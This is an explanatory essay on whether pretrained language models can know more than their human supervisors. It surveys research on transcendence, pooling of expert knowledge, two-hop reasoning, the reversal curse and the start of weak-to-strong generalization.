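# Can pretrained language models go beyond what their human supervisors know?

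## What it would mean for a model to know more than its supervisors

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the program gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one, usually one of the more likely ones.

Developers build such a program in two stages. The first, pretraining, is much larger than the second. The model goes through an enormous amount of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, and at each point predicts the next token from the ones before it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct next token.

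In the second stage, people train the pretrained model to be useful. They may label examples, such as marking a review as positive or a scan as showing a tumour. Paid raters may write demonstrations, which are good replies that the model learns to predict. Raters may also score replies that the model has produced. A separate program then learns to predict the scores, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes the model more likely to produce replies that would score well. Whoever supplies the labels, demonstrations or scores is the supervisor. In experiments, a smaller model often takes the person's place.

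The question is whether a pretrained language model can give correct answers that its human supervisors could not. Here, to "know" something means only to be able to give the correct answer, whether or not the model believes or understands it.

A model has more room to surpass people when it is trained on their grades than on their demonstrations, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an essay built around a small formal model, describes this as a use of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot spell out. His example is a summarizing model that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's evaluations of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham admits that the comparison is loose, because the raters had explicit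 rubrics and the human summarizers apparently had no incentive to meet them.

### Three yardsticks and four grades

Knowing "more than its supervisors" can mean knowing more than the supervisor who gave the labels, more than the best single expert, or more than is in all human writing. The first may be easy, because the paid raters who write demonstrations are mostly not experts, while the pretrained model has already been trained on experts' books. Cunningham suspects that such demonstrations do harm, because they teach the model to predict people who lack the niche information an expert would have. Knowing more than the best single expert is harder, but a good library also contains more than any one person knows. The third sense requires answers that nobody had written down, and only those add to what humanity knows.

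Cunningham makes the comparison exact for questions with numerical answers. Let a be the correct answer to a question, m the model's answer, hᵢ the answer of person i out of n people, and E the average over all questions. The model's error is E[(a − m)²], and the model reaches a grade if this error is no larger than that grade's benchmark in the table. The last column is for the worked example below the table.

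| Grade | Benchmark | In words | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | average of the people's errors | 2 |
| Medium | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | error of the people's average answer | 1 |
| Strong | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | error of the best person overall | 2 |
| Super-strong | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | error of whoever is best on each question | 0 |

(Cunningham's own version of the last formula puts the minimum on the signed difference, which would pick out the person who overshoots most. His gloss, "error of best human by question", calls for the form in the table.)

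A model can have a lower average error than any single expert and still be less accurate than one expert or another on every question. Suppose that on two questions expert A has squared errors of 0 and 4, expert B has 4 and 0, and the model has 1 and 1. The model averages 1 and each expert averages 2, but on each question one of the experts was exactly right. Anyone who knew which expert to ask on each question would have done better than the model.

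The model doesn't need insight to get its score either. On each question one expert is off by 0 and the other by 2, so the midpoint of their answers is off by 1, which gives a squared error of 1. A program that only averaged the two experts would get the same score as the model. This matters because the strong grade, if it requires a strict win rather than allowing a tie, is what the research literature calls transcendence. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for generative models and describes a chess model, trained on game transcripts, that could sometimes outplay every player in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition, which requires the model's average reward on the test questions to exceed that of every expert it learned from. A model can meet this definition by averaging many people's answers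 or by answering each question as the relevant specialist would.

Cunningham points out that the medium and strong grades have no fixed order. Even a super-strong model can be less accurate than the average of people's answers. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people answer 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4, but their average is exactly right. A model with a squared error of 3 would be super-strong on this question and still do worse than the average. Ties also count, so a model that always repeated the best-informed person's answer would be super-strong without adding any knowledge of its own. For a strict win, a model has to be closer to the truth than every one of the people. Cunningham thinks this takes something beyond averaging and specialization: filling gaps between different people's knowledge, better prior assumptions about what patterns the world contains, or tacit knowledge.

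Measuring whether a model knows more than its supervisors is also hard, because many benchmarks score models against labels that people supplied. A model that corrected the labellers' mistakes would lose marks. For recognizing dogs in photographs, Cunningham suggests taking new pictures of dogs, so that the tester knows what each picture shows without relying on anyone's judgement of the image. This wouldn't work for the meaning of an ordinary sentence, where people's judgement more or less is the truth and a model can at best agree with it.

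### Retrieval, recombination and extrapolation

Whether a model's answer is better than a person's is a separate question from where the answer came from. A model that completes "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo" does better than many people would, but it does so by retrieval, which means giving an answer that some source in the training text stated.

Recombination means giving an answer that no source states but that follows in a few steps from facts that sources do state. Cunningham's formal model includes an example with three hidden quantities, x, y and z. The numbers here are added for illustration. Ann has observed that x + y + z = 10 and x − y + z = 4, so she can work out that y = 3. Bob has observed that x + y + z = 10 and x + y − z = 8, so he can work out that z = 1. Neither can work out x − y − z, because Ann knows only the sum of x and z, and Bob knows only the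 sum of x and y. A program with both sets of notes finds that x = 6, so x − y − z = 2. Neither Ann nor Bob knew this, but it follows from what they had written down between them. Abreu and colleagues test for the same thing with what they call two-hop questions, where one expert knows the first fact, another knows the second, and no expert knows both.

A model extrapolates when it gives a correct answer that is neither stated in its training text nor derivable from it in a few steps. It is hard to say how many steps count as a few. The limit matters because, in a strict logical sense, a textbook that states the axioms of arithmetic already contains every theorem that can be proved from them, and on that view all of mathematics is recombination.

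Classical information theory supports this deflating view, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The theory's two standard measures are Shannon entropy, which tracks how unpredictable a source is, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. A fixed computation cannot meaningfully raise either. It would follow that mathematicians gain no information by proving things, and that AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games, without any human games, learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose another measure, epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and they conclude that computation does create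 information for such an observer.

If that is right, the line between recombination and extrapolation depends on how much work the derivation takes, and it will always be blurred. But novelty depends on more than the amount of work. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay of July 2026, reports that Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, distinguishes three ways in which an AI might settle an open problem. It might grind out a thousand-page proof that teaches people nothing, connect the problem to an idea from another subfield, or construct a new body of theory. The thousand-page proof may be the furthest from the axioms and still be the least interesting of the three. A fair working test for extrapolation is how long a competent person with all the relevant sources would need to find the answer. Needing only an afternoon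 suggests recombination, while failing to find it in a whole career suggests extrapolation.

### The argument for a ceiling

The everyday form of the argument is that a language model learns to imitate text people wrote, so it can be no better than people. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* recounts a version of this argument and rejects it. The technical form is that the process that generated the data is already a perfect model of that data, so no other model can achieve a higher expected likelihood. Training a model to maximize likelihood therefore trains it to copy that process.

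Cunningham's formal model gives conditions under which a computer can do no better than the person it learns from. Suppose one person records everything she has observed without error, and the computer starts from the same prior assumptions. It will then answer every question just as she would, including the ones she gets wrong. If she records only some of her observations, it will generally do worse. But the result needs all of those conditions. Real training text has many authors, whose errors partly cancel, and nobody has shown that a neural network shares their assumptions. The argument therefore fails to show that a model can know no more than the best single expert.

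Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, defends a more careful claim about where facts come from. She is responding to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods which build in human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess and Go, but Rogers argues in her post for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that games are a poor guide to language. A program can generate games by simulation, choose which positions to learn from, and get information of uniform quality, whereas somebody has to write each text. Sutton himself has said that language models are partly "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

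Models can now write their own training text, but Rogers argues that such text can improve only form, not content. A model can generate any number of sample summaries, which will teach another model what a summary looks like, but the facts in them must still come from people.

This seems right for one class of facts. If nobody has weighed a particular fossil, and nothing anyone has written bears on its weight, no amount of training on text will supply it. But Rogers limits her claim to domains where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to capture, which she contrasts with world physics and abstract logic. Her claim therefore doesn't cover mathematics, or conclusions that follow from published observations but that nobody has drawn. The ceiling would hold in those cases only if no feasible computation led from the text to the unwritten answer, and neither the likelihood result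 nor Rogers's point about facts shows that none does. Finzi and colleagues offer a small counterexample in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. The rules don't mention the moving shapes that emerge from them, but an observer too limited to simulate the whole grid benefits from learning those shapes and how they behave. Such an observer ends up with more structure than the generating process has.

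### The argument from prediction

The opposing argument starts from the training task. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, observes that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The author only had to pick the primes and multiply them, which is easy, but a program predicting the page from left to right sees the product first and must factor it. Similarly, scientists only had to run their experiment and report what happened, but a program predicting the results section of their paper has to work out the result beforehand. Predicting which error a person will make also takes a good model of her, even though she makes it without effort.

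*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of a disease that none of them understands. A model that keeps getting better at predicting the next line of those histories must eventually represent how the disease develops, which the doctors did not know. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related argument in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to predict text well enough, a model has to capture the reality that produced it, including what makes people think and act as they do. One could then ask the model what a person with far more insight than any real person would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

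The argument establishes that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that any model gets there. In Yudkowsky's example, pretraining rewards a model for factoring large numbers, which he says GPT will obviously not manage. Commenters on his essay argued that you can infer little about what a particular system will learn from what its task rewards.

Some evidence on the premise comes from *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, then a leading model, was right 56% of the time. Even the smallest model tested beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses ended up between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the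 odd way models split words into tokens, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

Models do beat people at predicting the next word, but the reasons give the argument less support than it needs. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the advantage mainly to memory and quantity of data. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Models predict proper names much better than readers do, and predicting a name requires knowing the fact in question. They also recall a passage from many pages back almost perfectly. Part of this evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the advantage comes from retrieval. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same worry about stored general knowledge, and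 adds that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. The people in the guessing game were also ordinary readers doing an unfamiliar task, so the result doesn't show that models can beat the best expert, let alone go beyond all written knowledge.

A decisive demonstration would be a model trained only by prediction that correctly answered questions none of the writers of its training text could have answered. Someone would have to check the answers against the world rather than human labels, and show that the text did not contain them. Cunningham looked for a clear case of a language model outdoing people through better prior assumptions and found none. Such a case has since become harder to isolate. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that by 2024 it was an academic question what a model trained purely on human text could do, since developers were adding synthetic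 data, human feedback and other training. Sutskever has also shifted his emphasis, suggesting when he spoke to Patel again in November 2025 that inadequate generalization might help explain why models do so much better on tests than in real use.

### A better answer than the one it gives

Even a model that had such an answer might not give it when asked. Cunningham imagines a model whose training text includes long records of astronomical observations that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks it where Venus will be on June the 16th, the most likely continuation is a well-informed person's reply, so the model gives the astronomers' answer, including their mistake. If someone instead has the same model, with the same weights, complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is what an observer would actually see, so the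 model gives the correct position if it has learned the pattern.

The case is hypothetical, but it illustrates the difference between what a model can do and what it ordinarily does. Latent knowledge is information or skill stored in a pretrained model that does not reliably appear in its ordinary answers. Elicitation means drawing it out by prompting, sampling or light training. If models have latent knowledge, a wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence that the model lacks the right one. Supervision could even make the model less likely to give the right answer. A grader who believes the astronomers' theory will mark the correct position of Venus as an error, and reinforcement learning on those grades will teach the model to repeat the theory.

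## Pooling the knowledge of many people

If a pretrained model contains better answers than its supervisors can give, the most obvious source is the other people who wrote its training text. None of them has to be exceptional. A chatbot that can discuss both contract law and organic chemistry already covers more subjects than almost anyone whose writing it learned from.

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can gain from the knowledge of many people. In denoising, the model combines many people's answers to the same question, so their separate mistakes cancel out. In selection, it draws on the people with the relevant expertise, such as lawyers for a legal question and doctors for a medical one. In generalization, it combines knowledge from different fields to answer a question that no one expert could answer alone, such as one that requires both law and cryptography.

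### Why plain imitation is not enough

The definition of transcendence given earlier needs a little notation. An "expert" is anyone whose output the model imitates, however little that person knows. Asked a question x, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward function scores the answers, say 1 for a right one and 0 for a wrong one, and R(f) is the average reward on the test questions when the answers come from f. A model f̂ trained on k experts transcends them if

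R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)).

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator never satisfies this inequality if every expert is equally likely to have written about every question. Such a model learns the average of the experts' distributions, f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x). If it draws its answers from that average, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's. For example, if three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time.

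So the argument for a ceiling holds in this idealized case, even with unlimited training data. Denoising avoids the ceiling by changing how the program picks an answer from the learned probabilities. Selection drops the assumption that everyone writes equally about everything, and generalization concerns questions whose answers are not in the training text.

### Denoising

When a language model picks its next token, a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how closely it keeps to its own probabilities. In the usual form, an option with probability p gets the weight p^(1/τ), and the program rescales the weights so that they sum to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Two options at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% at τ = 0.5, and to 98% and 2% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable option. (Zhang and colleagues' formula has the probabilities where standard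 practice has their logarithms, which alters the values in between but not the limit.)

If the model imitates the experts faithfully, its probability for an answer is the share of them who would give it, so always picking the most probable answer amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when the winner of this vote does better, on average, than the best expert.

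How much a majority vote improves on individual answers depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If people answer questions with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time independently of the others, a majority vote of five people is right about 68% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right (0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078). With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 40% of the questions, and are all right on the rest, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right 60% of the time, however many people vote.

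When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong one. For example, if two experts each give the correct answer 40% of the time and each otherwise gives a different wrong answer, their averaged answers are 40% correct and 30% for each wrong answer. Choosing the most common answer is then always correct, even though each expert is wrong 60% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a single teacher whose mistakes are random.

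Abreu and colleagues tested this with invented facts. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept its structure but had a language model make up new names for everything in it. This gave them about 25,000 fictional entities connected by 54,500 facts that a model could not have learned in pretraining. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief in place of each of the others. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old language model, on paragraphs by these experts. (Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller body of text.) With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, in line with the proof.

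The researchers made the errors in that world independent. Chess is a less artificial case. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the written record of each game, character by character. The networks weren't given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They were trained only on games by players rated below 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three strengths. A network lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

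At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. They surpassed their caps only when the temperature was low. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the 1000-cap network's chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits a simple account in which weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and different players make different blunders.

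Most positions beyond about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the vote in these games is not a literal count of many players' moves in the same position. The network must have pooled what players do in similar positions, which requires it to have learned what makes positions similar.

The network with a cap of 1500 did not transcend. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices did vary less as the cap rose. But this is a correlation across three datasets, and the networks themselves could be the cause. All three were the same small size, and a network that plays blind might be unable to get much above 1500 whatever games it learns from.

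A model can beat the best single expert by denoising, and by a wide margin if the experts' errors are independent. Denoising can't take it beyond what people have written, because the vote finds the right answer only if that answer is already the most common one. Zhang and colleagues state that their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. Their best experts were also weak players. Even at its best, the network with the 1000 cap had a less than even chance against the weakest Stockfish setting they used.

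### Selection

Voting can produce the right answer even when most voters don't know it. Suppose one specialist knows the answer to a question with ten options, and nine other people guess at random. On average, the right answer gets 19% of the vote and each wrong answer gets 9%, so the right answer wins. If the nine share a misconception instead, their wrong answer gets 90%. A model can then do better than the vote only if the specialist has written more about the subject than the other nine have.

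Abreu and colleagues put this as a theorem about two experts, a and b. Let g(a|x) be the probability that a piece of text about question x came from a, and let rₓ(fₐ) be a's expected reward on that question. For a model that draws its answers from the mixture of the two, transcendence requires that

E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever answers better must also tend to write more. The proof takes two steps. To beat a, the model must gain more by copying b where b is better than it loses by copying b where b is worse, so E[g(b|x)(rₓ(f_b) − rₓ(fₐ))] must be positive. To beat b, the same must hold with the letters exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

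The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If *a* is better on every question and also writes more, the expression is positive, but a model that copies *b* even occasionally does worse than *a*.

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when ill-informed people write the most. A lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and the reverse is true of a doctor. Each always gives the same answer to a given question. On a test that is half law and half medicine, each scores 70%.

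| Share of each subject's text that its specialist wrote | Value of the expression | Model's score at temperature 1 | Model's score near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | −0.24 | 58% | 50% |

In the last row, the model does worse than either expert. It does even worse at a lower temperature, because it then always repeats the expert who wrote more. Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors but makes a model repeat a popular misconception more consistently.

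Abreu and colleagues divided the facts of the fictional world into 5,000 clusters and had each expert know more about some clusters than others. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one version and 10% in another. A parameter α, varied from 0.8 to 1, controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy s on a cluster wrote down each fact in it with probability αs + (1 − α). With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy in both versions, and its accuracy rose with α.

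Even at α = 0.8, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster wrote down only a fifth of its facts, while one who knew it perfectly wrote down all of them. The experiment therefore supports the theorem's favourable case, but it did not test a world where ill-informed experts write the most.

One model answered nearly everything correctly after learning from people who each knew a hundredth of it, so the gain over the best single expert can be very large. On any one question, however, the model did no better than the specialist. In Cunningham's terms, selection can pass the strong grade but only tie with the super-strong one. Selection only retrieves answers, so it can't go beyond what people have written.

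### Generalization

A two-hop question might ask which award a film's writer received, when one expert knows only who wrote the film and another knows only which award that writer won. The writer is the bridge between the two facts. A model that answers correctly has done better than every expert on that question. Neither voting among the experts nor referring the question to one of them can achieve this.

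To test this, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert a single cluster of facts and no false beliefs. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs stating single facts. To teach the model the two-hop format, they also included 80,000 two-hop facts whose halves both lay within one expert's cluster. They tested it on about 65,000 two-hop questions whose halves belonged to different experts.

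The model recalled single facts almost perfectly but got only 34% of these questions right. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. If the model got that 20% by guessing, it worked out about a sixth of the rest. Its score rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples in training, and more varied wording of the single facts raised it to 37%. More varied wording of the two-hop facts had no effect.

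A counting argument suggests that the model should have done better. A program could memorize every two-hop fact in its training data separately, or it could store the single facts and learn one general rule for chaining them. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner with a bias towards simple solutions will choose the rule once the two-hop facts outnumber the single ones by enough to make up for the fixed amount of space the rule takes. Their own experiment had 80,000 two-hop facts and 54,500 single ones, and the model had to store the single facts anyway. Unless the rule took a very large amount of space, the model should have learned it. Either the network's bias towards simplicity is weaker than Abreu and colleagues assume, or chaining stored facts takes a lot of space in such a network.

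Accuracy rose most, to above 60%, when the model wrote down the bridge (the writer's name) before answering. Researchers call such written intermediate steps a chain of thought. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into two rounds of selection, because once the name is written down, what remains is a single-fact question that one of the experts could answer.

### Conclusions scattered over thousands of documents

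Two-hop questions require combining two stated facts. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied a looser kind of pooling, in which each document contains a little evidence and only the whole collection supports the conclusion. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out of context" because the evidence appears only during training, not in the question.

In a well-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The training documents never included the real name of City 50337. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the place in question, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized. When asked to name the hidden city, one of five that included Paris and Tokyo, the model was right 56% of the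 time. It could also use this knowledge without writing out any steps, putting 57% of its probability on the right food when choosing between local dishes and those of neighbouring countries.

Other tasks in the study required different kinds of pooling:

- From the results of individual coin flips, models had to tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4, though the models' answers were often wrong in absolute terms.
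- From single input-output pairs, GPT-3.5 learned simple functions such as x + 14 well enough to write them down as code. It struggled with more complicated ones.
- When the training data mixed two functions and never named either, GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Treutlein and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in more than size. They also built narrow datasets for each conclusion, whereas the clues in ordinary training text lie among vast amounts of irrelevant material.

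The coin task is perhaps the purest case of pooling in this literature, because one flip reveals almost nothing about a coin. A person who knew only one flip, or one distance in the city task, could not have answered the questions. Both tasks still involve recombination rather than extrapolation, since a person with all the documents could have worked out the answers, using a calculator for the coins and a map and compass for the city.

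### Facts a model stores but cannot use

Pooling also requires a model to recall a fact whichever way the question is asked, and often it can't. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements about people. When the statements put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the statements put the name first, its accuracy on the same kind of question was zero, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a randomly chosen one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, and neither did including other examples that appeared in both orders.

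Something similar seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the child only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this as tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained. Presumably many documents name Tom Cruise and then his mother, and few name them in the opposite order. If the question itself includes "A is B", a model can easily infer that B is A.

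This matters for two-hop questions because a model can't connect two facts if either is stored in the wrong direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, and they attribute this to the very uneven frequency of words and names in text. Rare facts may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

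*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers an explanation of the curse in a simplified network. One block of the network's weights stores the path from A to B, and another would have to store the path from B to A. Training only on forward statements leaves the second block at zero, so when asked in reverse, the network is no more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one. Remedies may change this less than their scores suggest. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had learned to answer in both directions and found signs that they stored each fact as two separate entries, one per direction, where a person would have learned a single fact.

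Even when asked about a fact in the direction they learned it, models struggle to use the fact rather than just repeat it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people until the models could report birth dates almost perfectly. They then taught the models the trivial task of saying whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. After training on examples from 10,000 people, the models were right about other people only about 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the models stated the month before answering, they were right 94% of the time. Training them to state the month first did little to improve their answers when they didn't state it.

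*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. On Berglund and colleagues' reversed questions, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, while the model with the facts in its prompt scored close to perfect. The model also did clearly better on simple syllogisms when the facts were in its prompt. The gap was smaller for a richer body of invented knowledge, which covered 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals here, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Questions about categories for which the model had learned only a single fact stayed hard with either method.

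They also found that they could fix this by putting the training documents in the model's prompt, having it write out what followed from them, and adding those inferences to the training data. The fine-tuned model then often matched or beat a model that had the documents in its prompt. The method added no outside information, so it is a practical example of Finzi and colleagues' point that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power.

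Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite, that fine-tuning worked better in their tasks than placing the evidence in the prompt. The two results are compatible. A model can reverse a statement while reading it, because that takes one logical step from one sentence. Estimating a coin's bias means averaging over hundreds of examples, which gradual training does well. Treutlein and colleagues also allowed at most 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, and their main comparison used the weaker GPT-3.5.

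### Two-hop questions in larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are now small or old, but earlier work gives little reason to expect that scale will remove the difficulty. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts, and found that the gap did not shrink as models grew. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies of what goes wrong inside the network. A model often finds the bridge correctly in its earlier layers, but the later layers fail to use it.

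Controlled experiments on larger models have been mostly discouraging as well. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that, without written steps, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned through fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a stricter test, in which the bridges had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard network answered almost none of these questions. A network designed to pass the bridge back through itself answered them almost perfectly when it was trained only on the answers. When it was trained on every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined, even while it still recalled both facts.

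A later instalment of Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tests models on a problem that doesn't require them to recall facts from training. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says who was born in the same year as whom, and the model has to work out one more birth year. Guessing scores 33%. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, only the largest standard networks did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text were added to the prompt.

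The leading commercial models are far larger and do better on real facts. In January 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published results for questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Few of these odd combinations seem likely to appear in the training text.

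These results may arise because models have trouble combining facts they haven't learned thoroughly. Tesla's age and the atomic number of radon appear in many documents and forms during pretraining, while an invented fact appears in only a few narrow templates. The success at combining one invented fact with one familiar fact also supports this explanation. But it is a conjecture, and even with well-learned facts, the better of these two models still gets two-fifths of the two-hop questions wrong.

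In practice, this limit matters less than it sounds, because a model can get around much of it by writing out its steps. With or without written steps, a model can generalize to answer a question that no single expert could, though so far it does this less reliably than voting and selection beat the best expert on average. The answer may not appear in any document. Whether it goes beyond all written human knowledge depends on how strictly one reads that phrase, since the facts behind it were already written down and a reader who had both facts could have quickly worked it out.

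A two-hop question also removes the hardest step, which is deciding which facts to combine. Asking for the award that a film's writer received specifies which two facts to join and in what order. Someone looking for a discovery has millions of facts and no such instructions. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three modes leave out what they call skill discovery, and none of their experiments required a model to find a question worth asking.

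## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Pooling works because many people make different mistakes, but a developer who fine-tunes a model may have only one supervisor, who may know less about the subject than the model does. Even when trained only on this weaker supervisor's labels, the stronger model often becomes more accurate than the supervisor. For example, if the supervisor labels a third of the examples wrongly, the model is often wrong less than a third of the time. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

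*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced both the term and the standard experiment. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models that surpass them. They had no such models to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

### The experiment

The procedure has four steps.

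1. The researchers take a set of questions with known answers, split it in half, and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half with the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels the second half, mistakes included. For a yes-or-no question its label is a probability, such as 70% yes.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels. It gets no true ones.
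4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling for the student.

They then test all three models on fresh questions and calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, writes out as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 70%, and the same model trained on true labels gets 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. It would be 0% if the student copied its supervisor perfectly, 100% if it matched the model trained on true labels, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor. Because the PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how far apart the supervisor and the model trained on true labels are. Scores of 90%, 91% and 92% would also give a PGR of 50%.

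Burns and colleagues informally describe the ceiling as everything the strong model knows about the task. But people supplied the true labels for most of their tasks, so a student with a PGR of 100% on those tasks would have gone beyond its supervisor, the small model, without going beyond people.

### Results on language, chess and human preferences

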